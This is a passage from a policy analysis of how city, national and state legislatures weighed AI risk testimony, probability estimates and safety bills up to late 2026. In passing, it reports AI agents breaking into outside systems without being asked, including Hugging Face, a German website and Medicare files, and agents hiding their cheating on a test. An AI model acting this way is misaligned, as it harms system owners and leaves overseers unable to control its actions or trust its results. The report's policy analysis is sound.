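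Other bills would let people sue companies that fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, and would require disclosure of some safety incidents. City agencies might have to report their incidents within 24 hours. Another bill would extend whistleblower protection to employees and some contractors who reasonably believe that AI conduct poses a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety. It would cover conduct that is dangerous but legal, which would fill the gap Helen Toner had described to the Senate.

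A person whose complaint led the city to recover money could also receive 25 percent of it. A single $25,000 penalty would yield $6,250, which is little for someone who might lose a job and valuable shares by speaking up. The reward would be a serious incentive only if a complaint led to many penalties.

The city's reach is the main limitation. The validation bill would apply to models on sale or in use in New York, so it would not have covered the internal test behind the Hugging Face breach. A shutdown switch would help only if people noticed the problem in time and the agents had not copied themselves elsewhere. Coxon told the Council that such switches might help for a while but that the leading companies needed to slow down, and a city cannot easily make them do that.

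Members also had more familiar concerns. Before the hearing, Gale Brewer, who chairs the Council's government operations committee, told CBS News that people would learn about deepfakes and that "algorithms can discriminate" (*New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*). The city also had local reasons to discuss jobs and data centres. World Journal cites a report that openings for entry-level technology jobs in New York had fallen 49 percent since 2022, and a poll in which 61 percent of voters opposed building AI data centres. The schools had restricted AI for most pupils below high school, and the governor had halted new data centres.

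Dugan reports that the Council scheduled 14 panels. The hearing lasted ten hours and eight minutes, with 106 speakers and 830 speaking turns, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts* by BetaNYC, a civic-technology group whose director also testified. That averages under six minutes a speaker, counting council members. News reports concentrated on the former employees and company witnesses, who were a small part of the hearing, and included little about how much of the day went to jobs, policing, children or data centres. No breakdown by subject appears to have been published, but BetaNYC has released a timed table of every turn, which a researcher could use to measure how the Council divided its attention between extinction and present harms.

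### What a stated probability rests on

At the start of the company panel, Menin asked each witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". In Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026), Dwyer answered "I don't know" and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". She concluded that no company there could quantify the risk, although Anthropic's chief executive had publicly done so years before.

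Her question was hard to answer as she put it, because a probability needs a defined event, a period, and an assumption about what people do in the meantime, and "the worst case" specifies none of these. The figures legislators have heard differ on all three.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Stated chance | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 10 to 20 percent | None given at Sanders's panel |
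| Tegmark | Civilisation collapses | "A lot higher than 20%" | If AI development stays unregulated |
| Coxon | People lose control of AI | More than 50 percent | "On the current path" |
| Saunders, 2024 | Something catastrophically dangerous happens | 10 percent or more | Within about three years |
| Amodei, quoted by Toner in 2024 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10 to 25 percent | None quoted |

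Coxon sounds far more pessimistic than Hinton, but he gave no probability for extinction and said only that loss of control "could" lead to it. Someone who thinks loss of control is 60 percent likely, and that it would kill everyone in one case out of four, would put the chance of extinction at 15 percent, which is within Hinton's range.

An insurer can estimate that 2 percent of drivers will crash next year by counting past crashes. There have been too few meltdowns for engineers to do the same, but they can combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps from a badly trained model to extinction. Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent is a judgement about how likely the outcome seems to him. Tegmark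 supported his figure by inviting people to visit a zoo and see which species was in the cages. That analogy may suggest a danger, but it gives no basis for choosing between 20 percent and 60 percent.

Such a judgement can still respond to evidence. Suppose two people put the chance of losing control at 1 percent and 20 percent, and agree that a breakout like the one at OpenAI was twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to about 2 percent and the second to 33 percent. They still disagree by a factor of more than 16, mostly because they started so far apart. This is one reason a committee cannot settle the matter by hearing about another incident.

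A company witness has good reasons to avoid putting a number on the risk. A low estimate may look ridiculous after an accident, and a high one could help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger and carried on. A witness may also believe that a figure would suggest more knowledge than anybody has. Former employees risk less by giving a number, which is easy to repeat and makes a vague view more definite. Atkinson's remark that he didn't think AI would kill us, for example, is compatible with a 10 percent chance that it will.

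### What a legislator could do with one

Dwyer was right that legislators don't have to settle whether the risk is 1 or 20 percent to decide that it deserves attention. Kennedy said much the same after Hinton's briefing, arguing that Congress had to take seriously even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species and endangering humanity. A 1 percent chance of killing New York City's 8.5 million people is equivalent, on average, to 85,000 deaths.

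But this reasoning needs some support for the 1 percent. Otherwise any witness could take over a committee's agenda by describing an enormous disaster and refusing to rule it out. Several participants in Schumer's doomsday forum had reportedly put the risk at zero, and to them the 1 percent is made up. Legislators should also hold claims about the dangers of acting to the same standard. If they accept a small chance of extinction as grounds for a pause, they have to consider the chance that a pause lets China dominate other countries, which also rests on judgement.

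For deciding on a bill, an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk is more useful than an estimate of the risk itself. A bill that cut the chance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8,500 lives on average in New York alone. But if the companies carried on with the same experiments in California, the bill would save nobody, even if the original risk were 20 percent. Menin could have asked the witnesses how much each of her ten bills would change their estimate, and why. They might have refused to answer that too, but their reasons would have been about the bills.

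She could also have pressed Dwyer on another part of the answer, that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case that we can keep under human control". This standard is stricter than anything in the Council's package, and applying it still requires a number, because a case is extremely strong only if it leaves a very small chance of failure. "What matters is the commitment to safety," Dwyer said, but nobody can check a commitment the way they can check a document. The Council could ask how small the chance of failure must be, whether OpenAI has written such a case for the model it is training now, and who outside the company has read it.

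Legislators can test a company's judgement by asking it to forecast events smaller than extinction, such as the chance that one of its agents will break into an outside system in each of the next four quarters. If the company said 2 percent for each quarter and break-ins then happened in three of them, either its estimate was much too low or it was extraordinarily unlucky, since the chance of that result at 2 percent is about 1 in 32,000 if the quarters are independent. In December, Khanna cited Amodei as saying that the world could be as little as six months from an AI botnet, a network of hijacked computers, bringing down the internet. "Could be" is too vague to score, but a stated percentage and a date would let members find out within a year how far to trust the forecaster. A poor record on break-ins would be a strong reason to doubt the same people's forecasts of extinction, although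 a good record would not prove those forecasts reliable.

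## Parliaments that publish their findings: the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, 2023 to 2026

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which stated how likely an AI catastrophe was, and by when. Two and a half years later, in New York, the companies' witnesses declined to do the same. The committee was examining what large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would do over the next three years. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative, chaired it, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was its specialist adviser. It heard 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee published this evidence along with its conclusions, so anyone can check how it reached them.

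### A threshold of a thousand deaths

California's SB 1047 did not specify a number for "mass casualties". The Lords committee found little agreement on terms among experts either, so it used the scale from the British government's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the country should prepare for.

| Level | Deaths | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 to 8 | £ millions |
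| Limited | 9 to 40 | £ tens of millions |
| Moderate | 41 to 200 | £ hundreds of millions |
| Significant | 201 to 1,000 | £ billions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | £ tens of billions |

The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which hit 30 percent of National Health Service trusts and cost £92 million, was "limited" by this measure. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, and a single attack that killed all 93 would have been "moderate". The top category has no upper limit, so it includes both an accident that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million.

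The committee was inconsistent about whether a catastrophe requires both the deaths and the damage. Its chapter on risk used "and/or", but the summary and the formal conclusion used "and". An AI-assisted attack on the payments system that cost £12 billion and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe according to the chapter but not according to the conclusion, which the government had to answer.

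The committee did not place existential risk on the scale and described it as a global threat to human life. In its basic scenario, governments and companies give highly capable AI a growing role in important systems to gain political, economic or military advantage. People then lose control, either by gradually handing over decisions or because the AI pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. For comparison, the committee cited estimates of two to five billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than seven billion from a biological extinction event.

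The table also omits bias, because harms such as a rejected loan application do not cause deaths or a million pounds of damage. The committee discussed discrimination separately, under "societal risks", where it gave no levels. It could therefore rank a phishing campaign against an engineered virus, but could not rank either against the harms Buolamwini had described to Congress.

### "Not likely" and "almost certain"

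The committee expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper over the next three years, with minor to moderate effects. It had good evidence for this from Lyric Jain, whose company Logically tracks disinformation. He estimated that Russia's campaign during the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million and that a private individual could now produce similar material for $1,000. He also said that the models' safeguards were stopping only 15 percent of requests for disinformation.

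The committee judged catastrophes "not likely within three years" but would not rule them out. It described three ways that one might happen. A model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent. Research had already shown models identifying pathogens that could cause a pandemic, explaining how to engineer them and suggesting suppliers who would be unlikely to raise the alarm, though an attacker would still need some expertise, the materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. Models might also become capable of hacking semi-autonomously across the internet. Or a model built into the power or water supply might suddenly fail, and engineers might be unable to find the fault. (When a bug disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, they found it in 45 minutes.)

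The committee was much more confident about existential risk. It judged it "almost certain" that such risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade. It accepted only a "remote chance" that they would materialise at all.

These phrases match a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "almost certain" means at least 95 percent, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent, and "remote chance" means up to about 5 percent. If the committee was using that scale, its forecasts are inconsistent. A disaster that is 80 to 90 percent likely not to happen by 2034 has a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening, the range Geoffrey Hinton gives for AI wiping out humanity. Yet the committee wrote in its summary that existential concerns were "exaggerated". It probably meant a chance of a few percent or less, but a minister could find support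 in the text for anything from 1 to 20 percent.

The word "materialise" is also unclear when applied to an existential risk. The risk exists once a system capable of causing the disaster exists, but the disaster might come years later or never. Someone who wants legislators to act before such a system exists needs a forecast of when it will appear, but the committee may have been forecasting the disaster.

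### From Russell's evidence to the committee's conclusion

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee based its view of existential risk largely on one session, held on 19 September 2023 and transcribed in *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Stuart Russell, who had testified to the US Senate eight weeks earlier, appeared alongside Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells language models. Stowell asked Blunsom whether language models presented limited or existential risk, and requested "a simple answer".

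Blunsom said he did not see a strong existential risk from language models that would call for a national response on the level of nuclear proliferation or climate change. The committee quoted the first half of that sentence in its report but left out the comparison. Russell mostly agreed about models as they then existed. He called them a piece of the puzzle and said they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a machine would need to overcome human resistance.

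Russell then explained the missing piece, which he had not had time to do in Washington. A program that plays the board game Go can look 60 or 70 moves ahead and beat any human player. A robot has to send commands to its motors 1,000 times a second, so looking 70 steps ahead covers less than a tenth of a second. People manage because they plan at several levels at once. They decide to attend a committee meeting, and decide later which foot to move. He said that a machine able to plan this way would be far more useful and far more dangerous, and that many research groups were working on it.

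Russell had also volunteered that some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20. The committee quoted only the 20-year figure. It also left out his account of how AI might end civilisation without superintelligence. In that account, systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths told him that this had "frightened the life out of me". A few questions later, Baroness Harding said she wanted to bring the panel back to risks that were already emerging or could emerge within one to three years.

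Both professors had answered a question about language models, but the committee's conclusion covers existential risk in general for ten years. Someone could believe that the models of 2023 could not threaten humanity but that something built on them by 2034 might. For the longer period, the committee had Russell's uncertainty, some researchers who called current capabilities "meaningfully different" from those needed, and surveys of people in the industry. Some of those surveys put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 percent. If human-level AI led to disaster in one case out of five, the risk would be 2 percent, so it was reasonable to conclude from those surveys that the chance was remote. That conclusion did not fit Russell's evidence well, because he had declined to rule out a much earlier date.

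The committee also reported a view that existential worries were distracting people from more immediate dangers, citing a witness named Arnav Joshi and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI companies. Elsewhere in the report, the committee warned that some organisations have an interest in playing risk down.

### The call to rebalance

The committee thought the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It cited a series of government decisions in 2023. In April ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce to develop British AI capability and encourage the use of safe models. In July they disbanded the AI Council, which advised on the wider use of AI. By September they had renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and disbanded the advisory board of a centre for data ethics. In November, after hosting a summit on AI safety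 at Bletchley Park, they turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into a "tunnel of safety and security risks", while skills and support for disrupted industries got less attention. Others disagreed. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work was still balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, who ran the taskforce, thought national security problems were urgent enough to come before opportunities.

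The government's figures mostly support McLean. It had allocated £100 million to the institute over two years, but in 2023 alone it committed about £1.5 billion, 15 times as much, to computing for researchers and companies. It was not funding the prevention of catastrophes at the expense of building AI. Within risk work, however, the committee listed a £400,000 competition to make AI fairer as evidence that the government was still interested in responsible innovation, and the institute's budget was 250 times larger. This comparison overstates the gap because there were other programmes, but it suggests that people worried about discrimination had a stronger complaint than people worried about growth.

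The committee's recommendations mainly served the second group. It asked ministers for "a more positive vision", more prominent reports on their national AI strategy, and funding for innovation and socially useful products. It also wanted ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers, and faster work on cybercrime, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation. Announcing the report, Stowell said that Britain should not miss opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", in a statement that Whittaker reproduces in *Large language models and generative AI*. As in Schumer's roadmap, those who wanted attention for present harms were on the same side as those who wanted AI to spread faster.

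An unlikely danger can deserve more attention than a likely one if it would kill far more people. A crime wave with a 90 percent chance of killing 100 people has an expected death toll of 90, while a disaster with a 4 percent chance of killing 5,000 has an expected toll of 200. The committee accepted this reasoning for catastrophes but not for extinction, which it said must not distract ministers. It called the lack of any agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot", and asked the institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve". These proposals go further than anything the US Senate working group recommended three months later.

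### The government's reply

Donelan (2024), then the science secretary, answered the committee's recommendations in groups on 17 April. She wrote that the government took catastrophic risks very seriously and was compiling a register of AI risks, from bias to catastrophe. She defined a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to "widespread and extreme impacts" if nobody reduced it. Her definition left out the committee's figure of a thousand deaths, so it gave no way to tell whether a forecast had come true.

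The committee had asked ministers to publish the register. Donelan said officials were developing and running it and would consult on their framework, but she did not promise to publish it. In her section on risk, she described the institute's plans to test models for misuse, loss of control and harm to society, and cited an international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio was leading, but she did not assess warning signs. She also did not say whether she agreed that fear of extinction was exaggerated.

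She said the government would not "rush to regulate", but she accepted that competition between companies was too intense to rely on voluntary promises forever, and that the most capable systems would eventually need some binding rules. She also said early work with lawyers suggested that businesses using AI could be responsible for faults that arose while somebody else was training the model, and that the law made it hard to hold the developer to account. Josh Hawley's proposals for AI agents address the same gap in liability.

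Stowell answered on 2 May. According to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, her letter called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". Donelan (2024) replied two weeks later under the headings of copyright, market competition and AI funding, and thanked the committee for recognising the work on safety tests. No heading covered warning signs for a catastrophe, which had been an immediate priority in February. The committee responded to an unsatisfactory answer by pursuing the interests of writers and musicians, which partly shows how it weighed the risks.

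When peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had won an election, they disagreed about how soon a catastrophe might happen but agreed on what to ask the government. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records that Lord Strasburger challenged the committee's three-year horizon, citing Hinton, and was alarmed by the "breakneck pace" of development with hardly any regulation outside the European Union. Knight (2024), a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, thought a catastrophe was not imminent but still called for a regulatory response. Kamall (2024), a Conservative who had helped to write the report, repeated its finding on catastrophic risk and asked what had become of mandatory tests.

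### Twelve challenges in the Commons

The House of Commons science committee began its inquiry into AI governance on 20 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and finished on 28 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. In an interim report of August 2023, the committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance. The list began with bias, privacy and misrepresentation, later included access to data and computing power, copyright, liability and jobs, and ended with existential risk.

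A list like this doesn't rank its items by importance. A threat to human life has the same standing as the price of computing time, and a government can respond with twelve paragraphs of equal length. The evidence was much stronger under some headings than others. On bias and privacy, the committee heard that London's police had used live facial recognition six times so far in 2023, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. A scientist from the National Physical Laboratory said that the software began to show bias against black people if operators set it to accept weaker matches, though he believed the police did not use it that way. The campaign group Big Brother Watch claimed to have seen documents showing that the police had used such settings in 2017 and 2018. The members could have settled this by asking for the settings. They had nothing comparable to ask for on extinction,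 and they worded that challenge conditionally, saying that if AI might threaten human life, then governance should protect national security.

They did, however, take a position on what AI is. The IPKat's *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023) quotes their view that nobody should see AI as "a form of magic", or as something that creates machines capable of improving themselves and making their own decisions. They described AI as similar to other technologies, in that people instruct a tool and use what it produces.

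The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of AI*, two days before Parliament dissolved for the election. The report returns to the twelve challenges, and Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable* (2024) notes that its recommendations were addressed to whichever party won. The committee was worried by suggestions that some developers had not given the AI Safety Institute access to models before release, and said the next government should be ready to legislate if voluntary arrangements and existing regulators fell short. The Lords committee agreed on this, although it had ranked the dangers rather than only listing them as the Commons committee did.

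Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, was still calling for an AI bill. The committee starts from the rights of people whom AI already affects, so the calls for legislation now also came from those concerned with near-term harms.

### The forecasts by late 2026

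The Lords committee's prediction about crime has held up best. The attack on the Monterrey water utility fits it well because AI sped up a familiar method and did not introduce a new one.

They were also right about voluntary commitments, to judge by OpenAI's reported weeks of silence about the German website that its agents had hijacked.

The committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027. So far, as it predicted, no AI system is known to have killed 1,000 people in Britain or caused tens of billions of pounds in damage. This is only weak evidence that the committee judged the risk correctly, because someone who had put the chance of such a catastrophe at 20 percent would also have expected none four times out of five.

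The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more informative test of the Lords committee's categories. The committee had listed loss of control among its threat models, but nearly all the immediate security risks it listed involved a person who wanted to do harm. The exception was a model that misinforms its users by mistake. The committee discussed agents that could move around the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks in its section on catastrophes, commenting that such abilities did not seem to exist yet but that sudden leaps were possible. Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. The ability had arrived within the three years the committee was considering, but the damage was modest. The committee's categories had no place for such a case, because it had assumed that a dangerous ability would come with a large death toll.

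The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating on a test. This falls well short of the planning Russell described, since they were trying to get a better score and did not have to overcome determined opponents. But they are closer to the systems he feared than the models witnesses discussed in 2023 were. The forecast for the decade depended on how far those earlier models were from such systems. It has not failed, and nobody can check it until 2034, but a committee writing today would have less reason to call it "highly likely". According to a House of Lords Library briefing, experts still disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk, and nobody knows how fast the relevant abilities will develop.

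The committee hoped that concern about extinction would decline as people understood the technology better and developed it more responsibly. Concern has not declined, and dozens of members of Congress were demanding urgent action in September 2026, although growing alarm does not show that the danger has grown. The Commons committee's description of AI has held up less well. It still fits someone asking a chatbot for a summary, but not 700 agents joining an attack that no person had ordered, or a company that says its own model leads a quarter of its research.

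There has been some progress on warning signs. Developers now set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and say whether their models have crossed them, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5. The Lords committee had wanted a public body to set the thresholds and assess the results.

### Canada's unfinished bill

Canada came closer to passing a law on AI than Britain did, but its parliament said less about the risks. In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, mostly a privacy bill, whose third part was an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output. It defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Under this definition, mass deaths would have counted only as harms to individuals, and damage to elections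 or to a community as a whole would not have counted.

The industry committee of Canada's House of Commons began hearing witnesses in September 2023. Bengio appeared the following February, seven months after testifying to the US Senate. He told members that machines might match or exceed human intelligence within two decades, and possibly within a few years, and that Canada was not ready. He wanted Parliament to pass the bill quickly, even if it was imperfect, and to require companies to register their most powerful systems with the government without waiting for the detailed rules, which would take years to write.

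Rights groups wanted nearly the opposite, and many asked the government to withdraw the AI part of the bill and start again. They complained that ministers had written it without proper public consultation, that national security agencies were largely exempt, and that enforcement would fall to an official under the industry minister, who was also responsible for promoting Canadian AI. The large American technology companies objected that the list of high-impact systems was too broad and said Canadian rules should match those elsewhere, but they did not oppose regulation outright.

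Bengio and the rights groups both wanted AI regulated by law, but they disagreed about how much to compromise to get a law soon. Neither side had to think the harm the other feared was imaginary. A flawed law that makes companies register is better than a good one that comes too late if superhuman AI may arrive within a few years. But if the main danger is decades of biased decisions and surveillance, a flawed law may be worse than none, because it will be hard to replace and companies will claim that it has dealt with the problem.

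The committee never had to choose between them. It started amending the bill in the spring of 2024 but stalled on the privacy sections and did not reach the part on AI. The bill died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. A committee that examines a bill reports its amendments, and this one had made none on AI, so its members' opinion of Bengio's forecast is as hard to establish as any US senator's.

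### Australia and the Medicare files

An Australian Senate committee on adopting AI finished its work in November 2024. Its title implied that Australians would use AI, and it concentrated on automated decisions, workers, creative industries, elections and the environment. It recommended a new economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI, with principles for identifying those uses and a list of examples. This was roughly what IBM's Christina Montgomery had proposed to the US Senate in 2023, except that the committee also wanted the list to expressly include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, whatever they were used for. The government dropped its plan for such a law in December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

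On 6 October 2026, the day after New York's hearing, Australian legislators held a hearing on an OpenAI agent that had reached files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. This was an ordinary near-term harm, since patients expect their records to stay private from people and software alike. Legislators could ask which files the agent had reached, how long it had been there and when OpenAI told the government without relying on any theory of superintelligence. But if nobody had instructed the agent to go there, the incident was also evidence about loss of control.

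The Senate's 2024 proposal would have dealt with only part of this. Rules about high-risk uses would bind a health agency that ran a model on patients' records, but they would hardly apply to an agency that had not used AI and found someone else's agent in its files. The recommendation on general-purpose models would have reached further, because it could have put duties on the developer. But OpenAI trains and tests its models mostly abroad, and the Royal Academy of Engineering had warned the Lords in 2023 that regulators would struggle to oversee models hosted in other countries. An Australian law can set conditions for selling a model to Australians, but those conditions would not cover an unsold agent that escapes from a test in an American data centre.

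## Which warnings became law in the United States

By early December 2026, only one of the AI harms that witnesses had described to Congress clearly had its own federal statute. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. Congress had passed no general law on biased software, companion chatbots or the safety of frontier models, although members had introduced bills on all three and some states had legislated on each. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before 3 January 2027.

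| Hearing or meeting | Harm | Remedy proposed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee, 2019 | Biased software | Audits and impact assessments | No federal law; Colorado passed a law in 2024 and weakened it in 2026 |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 2023 | Misuse of powerful models, loss of control | Licences, later government testing | No law |
| Senate Commerce field hearing in Dallas, 2024 | Fake intimate images | Criminal penalties, fast removal | Federal law, May 2025 |
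| California committees, 2024 and 2025 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Safety plans and incident reports | SB 1047 vetoed, SB 53 signed |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 2025 | Chatbots that harm children | Age checks, lawsuits | No federal law; several state laws |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 2026 | Rogue agents | Liability for developers and users | Hawley–Murphy bill, not passed |
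| Sanders's private briefing, 2026 | Human extinction | Ban on superintelligence | Bill not passed; Sanders will reintroduce it |

### Images, chatbots and discrimination

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN bill in June 2024. Cruz then held a field hearing in Dallas, where Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, described how a classmate had used AI to make nude pictures of her. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it in May. Platforms must now remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

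The act applies to people who publish the images and to websites that host them. It places no obligations on the company whose software made a fake, and large platforms, including Meta and Google, supported it. Congress can evidently act on a harm when the victims are sympathetic, but this law is poor evidence that it will regulate AI developers.

After parents testified in September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make companies check users' ages. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, soon proposed a rival framework covering safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another bipartisan pair, Andy Kim and Jon Husted, introduced a rival bill to forbid chatbots from encouraging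 self-harm or acting out romances with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals covering chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with the House, which had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless".

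California's legislature passed a chatbot bill, SB 243, days before the parents spoke to the Senate. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to plan for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. Legislators in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely copied it in 2026, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Consumer advocates consider SB 243 friendly to industry. NPR also found that technology companies had a large part in drafting many state bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. Such an exemption could cover ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used.

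Some families got a result through lawsuits first. Character.AI settled several suits in January 2026, including those brought by Sewell Setzer's family and by Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose 13-year-old daughter died in 2023. NPR counted at least 75 suits over harm from chatbots.

More laws would not necessarily protect children better. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills and argued that many repeat remedies that had not worked for social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. She preferred parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, which would let children keep using helpful tools.

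Discrimination is the harm with the longest record of testimony, but legal protections against it have fared worst. Colorado's 2024 law made companies take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

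### Catastrophic-risk bills in Congress

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework called for licences. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would instead make developers put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The bill had not passed by December 2026.

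Klobuchar and Cruz tried to repeat their partnership in September 2026. Klobuchar wanted developers to test models with government experts, mainly for nuclear and biological threats, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

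The senators soon disagreed over how far to go, and by 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz said any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). No markup appears to have followed. The same two senators had already passed a law together, so party hostility doesn't fully explain why the talks stopped. This time they were discussing whether the government could stop a company from releasing its main product.

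In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the largest models to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing safety. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power could therefore apply to a model that a company uses internally but has never sold.

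The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, began in a test of an unreleased model. As written, the bill would probably not cover the incident that prompted it, a gap that a hearing on the text could have exposed.

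Hawley turned his call for liability into the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into their systems. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. It would make developers liable when an AI system does harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

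Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secure systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. The bill's scope depends heavily on whether a system must meet all the criteria or only one. If one is enough, the bill might ban models that few people would call superintelligent, because OpenAI's agents have already entered a secure system without permission. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

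### What the states passed

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of dangers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It does not require outside audits or let the state block a model's release.

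New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois has since passed SB 315, a law on the safety of frontier models.

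A similar bill failed in Utah after the White House intervened. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wanted large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. The administration then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

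### The dispute over preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress may bar states from regulating certain subjects altogether. This is called preemption, and it could invalidate the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

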